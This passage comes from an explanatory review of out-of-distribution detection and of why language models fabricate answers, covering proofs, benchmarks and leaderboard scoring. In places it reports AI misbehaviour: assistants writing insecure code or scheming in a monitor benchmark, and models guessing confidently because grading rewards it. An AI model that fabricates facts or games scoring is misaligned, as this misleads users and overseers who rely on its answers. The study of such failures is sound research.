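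A third explanation is that an input can have high density without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but practically every real sequence has about 600 heads. Like the all-heads sequence, a flat grey image has a high likelihood but does not resemble a typical sample. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low, but reports that results for the same pair of datasets vary drastically between models. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that the density can peak sharply around simple images, but the peak occupies so little volume that the model would almost never generate them.

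There is also a dissenting view that blames the design of the models. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) found the problem much milder in models without convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches. This may explain how severe the effect is, but Li and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

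p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of familiar data provides only the denominator. They take familiar data from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92, because it simply ranks larger numbers as more suspicious.

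The compression correction fits this account, since the compressor roughly estimates the missing numerator. Any such estimate will work better for some unfamiliar inputs than for others. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested another ratio method on images of house numbers at different brightness levels. The method's AUROC was 0.995 on the darkest images and 0.312 on the brightest.

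### When detection cannot be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on familiar examples approaches the lowest achievable error as it gets more examples, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove that this is impossible in general when the two distributions can overlap. The best decision about an input that could come from either distribution depends on how common it is in each, and the algorithm has no examples from the unfamiliar one. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector.

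Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries. Detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance τ separates the two. The algorithm can then accept everything within τ of a familiar example and flag the rest, covering more of the familiar region as examples accumulate. If the familiar region is also limited in size, the number of examples needed can be fixed in advance. Detection can also be learnable without the gap if the probability densities are sufficiently smooth.

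These results are compatible with detectors doing well on benchmarks, where the unfamiliar data are often far from the familiar data. They are less reassuring for a coding assistant, because two install commands that differ by one character can refer to a well-known package and an attacker's copy, and no one knows a safe value of τ for a language model's representations.

### Detection inside language models

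Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested detectors on conversations in which an assistant misbehaves (*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, 2026). Commercial safety classifiers are trained on so many kinds of misbehaviour that it is hard to find a new one, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted dataset and held back seven kinds. At a 1% false-positive rate, a classifier built on Google's Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind but on average only 38.8% of the new kinds. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised the average for the new kinds to 45.7%.

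Results varied widely around the average. When the assistant had written insecure code, the classifier caught none of the conversations, and the best combination caught 1.8%. Adding the Mahalanobis distance also made the detector flag 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Putting 20 Swahili examples into the reference data cut this to 7.6% without reducing detection of misbehaviour. This fix takes little effort, but someone first has to notice each harmless shift in the inputs.

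Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, followed the passage from familiar to unfamiliar text in smaller steps. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few active "concepts" from a long list. For an activation x, it computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, z holds the strengths of the concepts, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, b and D to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzᵢ, which rewards accurate reconstructions that use few concepts. If an input is unfamiliar, the autoencoder should need more concepts, reconstruct the activation less accurately, or both. The researchers combined the two signs in a score that they also call energy, although it has nothing to do with the logit-based one:

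F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]

The constant s is the median reconstruction error on training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which concept i was active. A concept active on half of the examples has a weight of zero, and one active on 1% of them has a weight of 4.6.

For a clean test, they trained a small GPT-2 model on simple children's stories without typos, reading one character at a time, and then added typos to a growing share of the words. The number of active concepts rose almost in a straight line, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. The new score separated clean text from text with typos better than two older ones did:

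| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The score also responded to style. It averaged 528 on the training stories, 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare.

Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Typos in 5% of the words cut its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active concepts grew as typos increased. Accuracy also fell from 91.3% to 86.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano, whose internals the researchers could not inspect. On a version of the exam designed to exclude memorised questions, Llama's accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 46.3% with typos in 75% of the words. Typos may therefore have caused some of the larger drop on the original exam by preventing the model from recognising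 questions it had memorised.

The evidence that the extra concepts cause the errors is weaker. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that its concepts on error-filled speech transcripts resembled those on clean text. Its score on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but its score on clean text rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so practice at the task could account for most of the gain. Using the method as a detector requires access to the model's internals and a good autoencoder, and the best alarm threshold depends on the kind of shift.

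### How often an alarm is right

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, as with the rare invented package names discussed earlier. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 30% of familiar ones, and 5% of a coding assistant's requests are unfamiliar. Among 10,000 requests, it flags 475 of the 500 unfamiliar ones and 2,850 of the 9,500 familiar ones, so only about 14% of its alarms are right. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% without lowering the detection rate would raise this to 83%, but the results of Feng and colleagues suggest that detection falls sharply at such a strict threshold. If the detection rate fell to 46%, 71% of alarms would be right, but the detector would miss 270 of the 500 unfamiliar requests.

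Even when the detector correctly flags a request as unfamiliar, the answer may be right. In the earlier example of internal code, the assistant gets 40% of unfamiliar requests and 2% of familiar ones wrong. If, within each group, the detector is no more likely to flag wrong answers than right ones, about 7% of the flagged requests have wrong answers, roughly twice the overall rate of 3.9%. That may justify an automatic search of the documentation, but hardly a refusal. Comparing several sampled answers is a more direct test for fabrication.

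### Estimating the damage before release

The simplest way to estimate the damage is a perturbed benchmark, a set of altered questions such as GSM-Symbolic or the MMLU questions with typos. Comparing each altered question with its original largely cancels out differences between questions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* compares different alterations by plotting performance against the perplexity of the altered statements, which shows how quickly performance declines as text becomes less familiar. As with GSM-Symbolic, performance may drop partly because the altered questions are harder or because the model memorised the originals. A perturbed benchmark also gives little information about changes that the tester did not think of.

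A model cannot have memorised data newer than its training cutoff, and such data include changes that no tester designed. For a coding assistant, a tester could compare tasks that use packages released in the six months before the cutoff with tasks that use packages released in the six months after. A sudden drop in performance at the cutoff would suggest that the assistant relies on having seen the package. A gradual decline could mean that the tasks became harder, or that the training data contain little about packages released shortly before the cutoff. The assistant must not have web access during the test unless it will have it when deployed. The next model may train on these tasks, so testing it would require newer ones.

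A leave-one-domain-out test simulates a new kind of input. The tester trains on all domains but one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each domain. Feng and colleagues did this with their seven kinds of misbehaviour. To check whether a classifier trained on six kinds caught the seventh only because it resembled one of the six, they also trained classifiers that each saw only one additional kind, and counted how many cases at least one of these caught. Training on all six together did much better than this for hidden tool use and scheming, but about the same for most of the others, so more varied training data helped with some new failures but not reliably.

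Holding out a domain is practical for a detector or a fine-tuned model. Few organisations can afford to repeat a large language model's pretraining without, say, any Python code, so the domain is usually held out only from the later stages of training.

### Allowing for variables nobody observed

Importance weighting, described in the previous section, can turn a test result into an estimate for a different mix of inputs, but only if the tester can see everything relevant that changed. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out two ways to miss a relevant change. The change may lie outside the text, such as in the experience of the person who wrote a request, or it may be in the text but absent from the numerical representation used to compute the weights.

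Their starting point is a standard estimate that combines weighting with a model g that predicts the loss ℓ on each input:

estimated loss = average over P of α × (ℓ − g) + average over Q of g

As before, P is the test distribution, Q is the distribution in use and α is the importance weight. The second term predicts the loss on the new inputs, and the first corrects the prediction using known answers from the test. Q needs no labels. The worst case then adds a margin for what the tester did not observe:

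worst-case loss = estimated loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The data determine σ and ν. σ measures how badly g predicts the loss, and ν grows as the weights become more uneven. The other three describe the omitted variables. C_Y measures how much they would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely those two effects are correlated.

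In the earlier example, internal code made up 1% of the test and 5% of use, and the weighted error was 3.9%. If g predicts the average error for each type of request, σ is about 0.15 and ν about 1.08. Suppose the internal code in use is also older than the code in the test, and nobody recorded its age. The worst-case error is then 5.5% if the product of ρ, C_Y and C_D is 0.1, and 8.7% if the product is 0.3.

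The method's weakness is that testers cannot determine that product from the data. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding a variable that the tester does have, measuring how much difference it makes, and using the result as a guide. Plausible values vary widely. When Lin and colleagues trained models to minimise the worst-case loss, a product of about 0.8 worked best on one dataset and 0.06 on another. Like ordinary importance weighting, the method also gives no result for a library entirely missing from the test.

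The researchers tested the method on GPT-4.1, using MATH, a set of competition problems, as the test distribution and MATH-Perturb, which alters those problems, to represent deployment. The standard estimate was too optimistic when the alterations kept the solution method, and more so when they changed it. Raising the assumed strength of the omitted variables eventually brought the worst-case estimate into line with the true result. Some value was bound to do this because the margin can grow without limit, and the researchers needed the true answers to find it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the standard estimate is too optimistic than that a tester can correct it in advance.

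The results also linked detection to estimation. Most of the simpler models used to compute the weights detected almost no difference between the original problems and those that needed a new solution method, so they gave nearly every problem the same weight and the adjustment had little effect. GPT-4.1's own representations showed a much larger difference, and using them required the smallest allowance for omitted variables.

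## Why models fabricate content

A model can make up an answer to an ordinary question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Web text is full of birthdays, so this was a familiar kind of question. Pretraining produces models that invent dates, and the way developers grade models afterwards also contributes.

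### From generating answers to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The distribution behind the training data is p, and the model's distribution is p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E. They assume that the training data contain no errors, so the model's errors cannot be copied from the data.

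A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that outputs random training texts. A proof that a model fitted to the distribution of language must make errors therefore has to show that it differs from both.

It does this by turning the model into a classifier. In the Is-It-Valid problem, half the examples are valid texts drawn from p and half are errors picked uniformly from E, and the task is to tell which are which. A language model can attempt this by accepting a text x if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejecting it otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of examples that it gets wrong. Then

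err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the accepted texts.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. The first is to accept an erroneous text as valid. Each such text has probability 1/(2|E|) in the classification problem, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so these mistakes add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

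Now suppose it rejects valid texts. If the rejected texts have a total probability of b under p, the valid ones among them make up b/2 of the classification problem. The model gives the rejected texts a total probability of at least b − δ. At most |V| of them are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model, so the errors among them have a total probability of at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

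Leaving abstention aside for now, if a person's birthday is absent from the training data, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It misclassifies only the true date, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73%.

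The bound would be useless if δ were usually large. Call the accepted texts T, and suppose that the model gives them 70% of its probability although they make up only 60% of p. Multiply the model's probability for every text in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss becomes

loss(s) = constant − p(T) × log s + log[s × p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T)]

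The slope of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T) = 0.1, so making s slightly smaller reduces the loss. If the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, training will tend to close the gap between p̂(T) and p(T). δ is the size of the slope, which is zero when no such adjustment helps.

A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A model that spread its probability evenly over all plausible texts would have a δ of zero without having learned anything. The measurements of GPT-4 before reinforcement learning, mentioned earlier, suggest that real base models are also calibrated in stronger senses.

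### Facts that appear only once

The bound links fabrication to the difficulty of recognising valid statements, which varies greatly by subject. A model can learn to recognise misspellings it has never seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so learning some people's birthdays does not help it judge whether a birthday given for someone else is correct.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. Suppose ten sentences in a corpus give birthdays. Five give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and three give those of three different obscure people, so the singleton rate is 3/10. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then gives about a 30% chance that the next such sentence will be about someone who is not in the corpus. The classifier does no better than chance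 on those people, so its error rate, err_iiv, is at least about 15%. The bound doubles err_iiv, which puts the generative model's minimum error rate at about 30%.

The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for luck in which facts the corpus happens to contain. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and a δ of 0, the guaranteed error rate is

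0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. With one million examples it is under 8%, and with 100,000 the formula guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a simple calibrated model can keep the error rate to about 20.1% in the main example, so the guarantee is close to the best possible. That model memorises every date it has seen and picks at random for everyone else.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not eliminate fabrication. A calibrated base model learns to abstain about as often as the writers of its training data did, and the questions those writers could not answer have little connection to the ones the model gets wrong.

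The theory assumes that facts are random and independent and that each can be written in only one way. These assumptions fit birthdays much better than software packages, since most useful packages appear in thousands of files. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede a similar point about academic references in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument. Publications tend to be mentioned repeatedly, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing them. This does not contradict the theory, which gives only a lower bound on errors, but something else must cause the invented references. The paper suggests that neural networks are poorly suited to storing lists of titles. Package names may combine both problems, since they follow conventions that make an invented name look right, and whether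 a particular name has been registered is close to arbitrary.

Some errors have little to do with missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, probably because it receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and answered correctly.

### Does generating one token at a time cause it?

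A popular explanation, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun has put forward, is that small errors compound. If each token has an independent chance ε of going wrong and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, the probability of a correct output is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000, and less than 0.01% for 10,000. Coding agents routinely write more than 10,000 tokens and still complete their tasks, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

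The share of answers that contain an error depends on whether errors are independent. At one error per 1,000 tokens, a thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each contain about 1,000 errors. If the errors are independent, 63% of the answers have at least one. If they come in clusters of 20, only 5% do. Models can also correct themselves. If a model repaired nine out of ten independent errors before finishing, the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer would rise from 37% to 90%.

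Because each word a model generates depends on the words before it, a model may generate false claims that support an early mistake. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but the models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 was prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers presented such claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could therefore reject most of these claims, but had still generated them to support the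 first word of the answer.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. Reasoning models now do this by default, so this failure has probably become much rarer. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly in the experiment, its reasoning nearly always contained a claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

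Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same snowballing effect in long factual answers from open models of up to 32 billion parameters. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, after a false claim, the next claim was more likely to be false, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Difficult topics could produce this pattern without snowballing, but the pattern persisted when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed true and false claims.

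The paper concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but its own figures do not support this. It reports the rate of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative increase by the end. Multiplying the two gives the rate at the end:

| Model | Start of answer | Relative increase | End of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
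| Qwen3 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The largest model gets worse faster as an answer goes on, but even at the end it makes far fewer unsupported claims than the smallest. A model that starts at 63% also has less room to get worse.

Chakrabarti traces the deterioration to how a model's probabilities differ from those of a stronger model. For each candidate token x, let

d(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_stronger(x)

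The average of d² is the sum of the square of the average d, which Chakrabarti calls bias, and the variance of d, which he calls risk. Both jump at a first false claim. The model's own uncertainty about the next token falls back within one token, but risk takes three to five tokens to halve. So for a short time the model is confident even though the stronger model would disagree sharply about some of the options. When Chakrabarti adjusted the probabilities to reduce risk while keeping the average d fixed, the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This is decent evidence that early mistakes cause later ones, but the adjustment consults a stronger model at each affected token, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

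Word-by-word generation can make fabrication worse in long answers, but it is not the root of the problem. Kalai and colleagues stress that their bound does not depend on next-word prediction and applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, including one that produces a whole answer at once. They also point out that people speak one word at a time. The birthday example supports their argument, since a wrong date is a fabrication even when it is the entire answer, and a model that did not generate word by word would still invent birthdays.

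### Signals that a name is familiar

To decline a question, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activations down into features, similar to the sparse autoencoder "concepts" described earlier, and traced how the features affect one another. One group of features, active by default when the model acts as an assistant, leads it to say that it can't answer. A second group responds to familiar people and things and suppresses the first.

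When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name, suppresses its default of declining to answer, and replies "basketball". For the made-up name Michael Batkin, the default stays on and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model invented an answer.

The signal can also misfire without interference, because the model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The name was familiar enough to turn off the default, but the model could not recall a real title. A coding assistant might make the same mistake with a plug-in for a well-known library.

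*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found similar signals for athletes, films, cities and songs in Google's Gemma 2 models. Strengthening the signal for a known entity made the chat model less likely to refuse questions about unknown ones. The autoencoders used to find the signals were trained on the base model, which suggests that post-training taught the chat model to use signals already created in pretraining. Both studies covered narrow kinds of question in models that are now old, so they show that the mechanism exists but give little idea of how much fabrication it causes.

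Even when a model has learned the relevant facts, it may not use them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described two similar scientists in one paragraph, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist fitted the description. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The researchers also asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

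Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that were frequent in pretraining, such as that between short distances and walking. Their experiments fit this account, but their theorem adds little support. It assumes that the prompt does not change which of two candidate answers the model favours, and it follows almost directly that the model will give the more frequent one. Some of these errors are closer to faulty reasoning than to invention. The experiments do show that giving a model more facts would not prevent every false answer.

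### Why post-training leaves the problem in place

Post-training does not have to preserve calibration, so in principle it could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know the answer. It has reduced fabrication considerably, but Kalai and colleagues argue that further progress is difficult because developers choose models by their scores on tests that reward guessing.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a guess has probability c of being right, its expected score is c, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever c is above zero. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, the grading instructions could give that answer a lower score than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Search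 only partly helps, because a model that finds nothing still gains by guessing.

The remedy they propose is a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score of answering is

c − (1 − c) × L

which is above zero when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 preprint misprints the 3 as 2.) If a coding assistant is 60% sure of a package name, its expected score for naming it is 0.6 points under ordinary grading. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is −0.6, so the assistant should say that it is unsure.

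The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. The scores per 100 questions are then:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 0 |
| 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 | 0 |
| 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 | 0 |

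Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and adding this format to existing tests because separate hallucination tests have little influence on leaderboards. A model that knows the penalty can hold back when a wrong answer would lose points and guess otherwise. When told that there was no penalty and to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini.

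Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On the ordinary test, the safeguard reduced errors but cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. It also lowered accuracy but raised the average score under the penalty for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

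In the same experiment, when the stated penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Telling a model the penalty is evidently not enough to make it cautious. Training it on scores that include the penalty might be enough, but the researchers did not try that. Their claim that leaderboards perpetuate fabrication is plausible, but it rests on an argument about incentives, not on a comparison of models trained under different scoring rules.

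*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of fabrication, a lack of knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, without separating them empirically. It compares questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at producing the right citation in both cases, but the honest reply differs. If fabrication differs between the two, a lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

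### Is hallucination inevitable?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) argues that no language model can avoid hallucination. Its first proof lists all possible models (h₁, h₂, ...) and all possible inputs (s₁, s₂, ...), and defines the correct answer to each input sᵢ as something other than model hᵢ's output. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. A second theorem extends this to infinitely many errors per model, but its printed proof contains a slip. It picks the model for input number k by the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k, so the proof still guarantees only one error per model. Repeating every model infinitely often in the list would fix this.

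We can learn little about real use from this kind of argument, because it defines the truth to contradict the models, and the inputs on which they fail may be ones that nobody would enter.

Another of their proofs uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Suppose a model that always answers yes or no were wrong about only finitely many programs. Someone could put the correct answers for those programs in a table and use the model for the rest, which would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. Programmers do ask whether a loop will terminate, so this problem is closer to practice, but an assistant can still answer correctly for many loops.

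Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Their bound allows for this because a model that always abstains where the training data would give an answer has a δ close to 1, which reduces the minimum error rate it guarantees to zero. Post-training can therefore produce a model that avoids errors by giving up calibration as the theorem defines it.

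The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as a failure. In their proofs, Mohsin and colleagues require the model to match the correct answer, and they regard a refusal as a sign of incompleteness. A refusal contains no false content, so it is not a hallucination by the definition used here, and Kalai and colleagues have the stronger argument. But their example also shows that avoiding hallucination is not enough, because a system that refuses nearly everything is of little use. The practical question is how many right answers a model must give up to avoid the wrong ones.

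Withholding a model's low-confidence answers can also remove many correct ones, even when the model is well calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, in which the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlapped as researchers have observed in real models. Under the distributions it assumed, a threshold strict enough to remove 79% of the wrong answers would also remove about 53% of the right ones. The share of all questions answered wrongly would fall from 25% to about 5%, and the share answered correctly from 75% to about 36%. Better calibration would not reduce this loss, because the scores were already almost perfectly calibrated, but a score that better separated right answers from wrong ones would.

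*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives a reason the overlap may be hard to remove. It considers a system with limited memory that has to tell random facts from non-facts, with error measured by cross-entropy. The best strategy gives the same high confidence to every fact and to some non-facts. Any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts those non-facts, and only more memory reduces their number. Looking names up in a package registry, as discussed earlier, avoids this limit.

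## Measuring and catching fabricated content

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and published rates differ in both what they count and what they divide by. Take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall. At its highest setting the model answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore got about 12% wrong, and the remaining 9% of its replies were partly right or declined to answer. These figures give three different rates:

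| Wrong answers divided by | Rate |
|---|---|
| All questions | 12% |
| Questions answered either rightly or wrongly | 13% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 57% |

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the formula in the last row. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. This is useful to know, but it can make comparisons between models odd. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have a rate of 100%, while one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

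A model's hallucination rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per response. If 20% of a model's claims are false, independently of one another, and each response makes five claims, then 67% of responses contain at least one false claim.

The choice of questions can affect a measured hallucination rate even more than how the rate is calculated. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 family achieves a rate as low as about 1% without web search on LongFact, which tests long answers on well-documented topics. On the paper's own benchmark, HalluHard, models from the same family averaged between 65% and 85%, also without web search. HalluHard covers more obscure material and requires a citation for every factual claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited work doesn't exist or doesn't support it, so even a true statement fails if the model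 cites the wrong source.

### Three benchmarks compared

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions for *AA-Omniscience*, covering 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped the questions that had become too easy. The net score applies the 1-point penalty for wrong answers discussed earlier, so guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence.

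Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, 4%, which means that at most 4% of all its answers were wrong. When the model came out in November 2026, Martindale (2026) reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that it was the least likely to hallucinate. But versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, it must therefore have answered no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly, and declined or only partly answered most of the rest.

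Which of the two is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If Gemini got 65% right, near the most it could have, and so about 1.4% wrong, it would score higher than Fable once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 1.3 times the credit for a right one. If it got fewer right, the penalty would have to be higher. A penalty well above that seems reasonable for an install command that might fetch malware.

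A low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows much. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that would be a poor choice for questions about law or medicine.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. In the first three domains, the hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the grader could check, with up to five claims sampled from each response. A refusal contains no claims, so it does not affect this rate. In coding, the rate is the share of all responses that contain an invented package, import or function call, so a refusal is counted as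 a response without a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues published their scores in February 2026. Without web search, average rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode to 85.1% for GPT-5 nano. With search, the lowest was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5. Current models are several releases newer and probably do better. The averages combine a share of claims with a share of responses, so they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often a user will encounter a false claim.

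The conversations showed a version of the snowballing described earlier. In the domains that required citations, hallucination rates tended to rise in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a first turn reappeared later. In coding, the rate fell from turn to turn. The requests usually started broad and narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for fabrication.

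Fan and colleagues also tested abstention separately, using 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers they had invented, and others were about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented works and more likely to fabricate details about the obscure ones, perhaps because the training data contains enough traces of a real work to prompt a guess. A test that used only invented works would therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

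The third benchmark, run by Vectara, which sells retrieval software, tests summarisation. Each model summarises a set of articles, and Vectara uses a detector called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) to look for content that the article does not support. The set has more than 7,700 articles, ranging from 50 to 24,000 words, according to dev.co's *hallucination leaderboard*. Vectara keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking the scores.

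This test passes a summary that faithfully repeats a false article and fails one that adds a true fact from the model's memory. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would invent an answer without a source document. The test is relevant to a company whose assistant mostly summarises internal documentation, but the other two are more relevant if the assistant recommends packages from memory.

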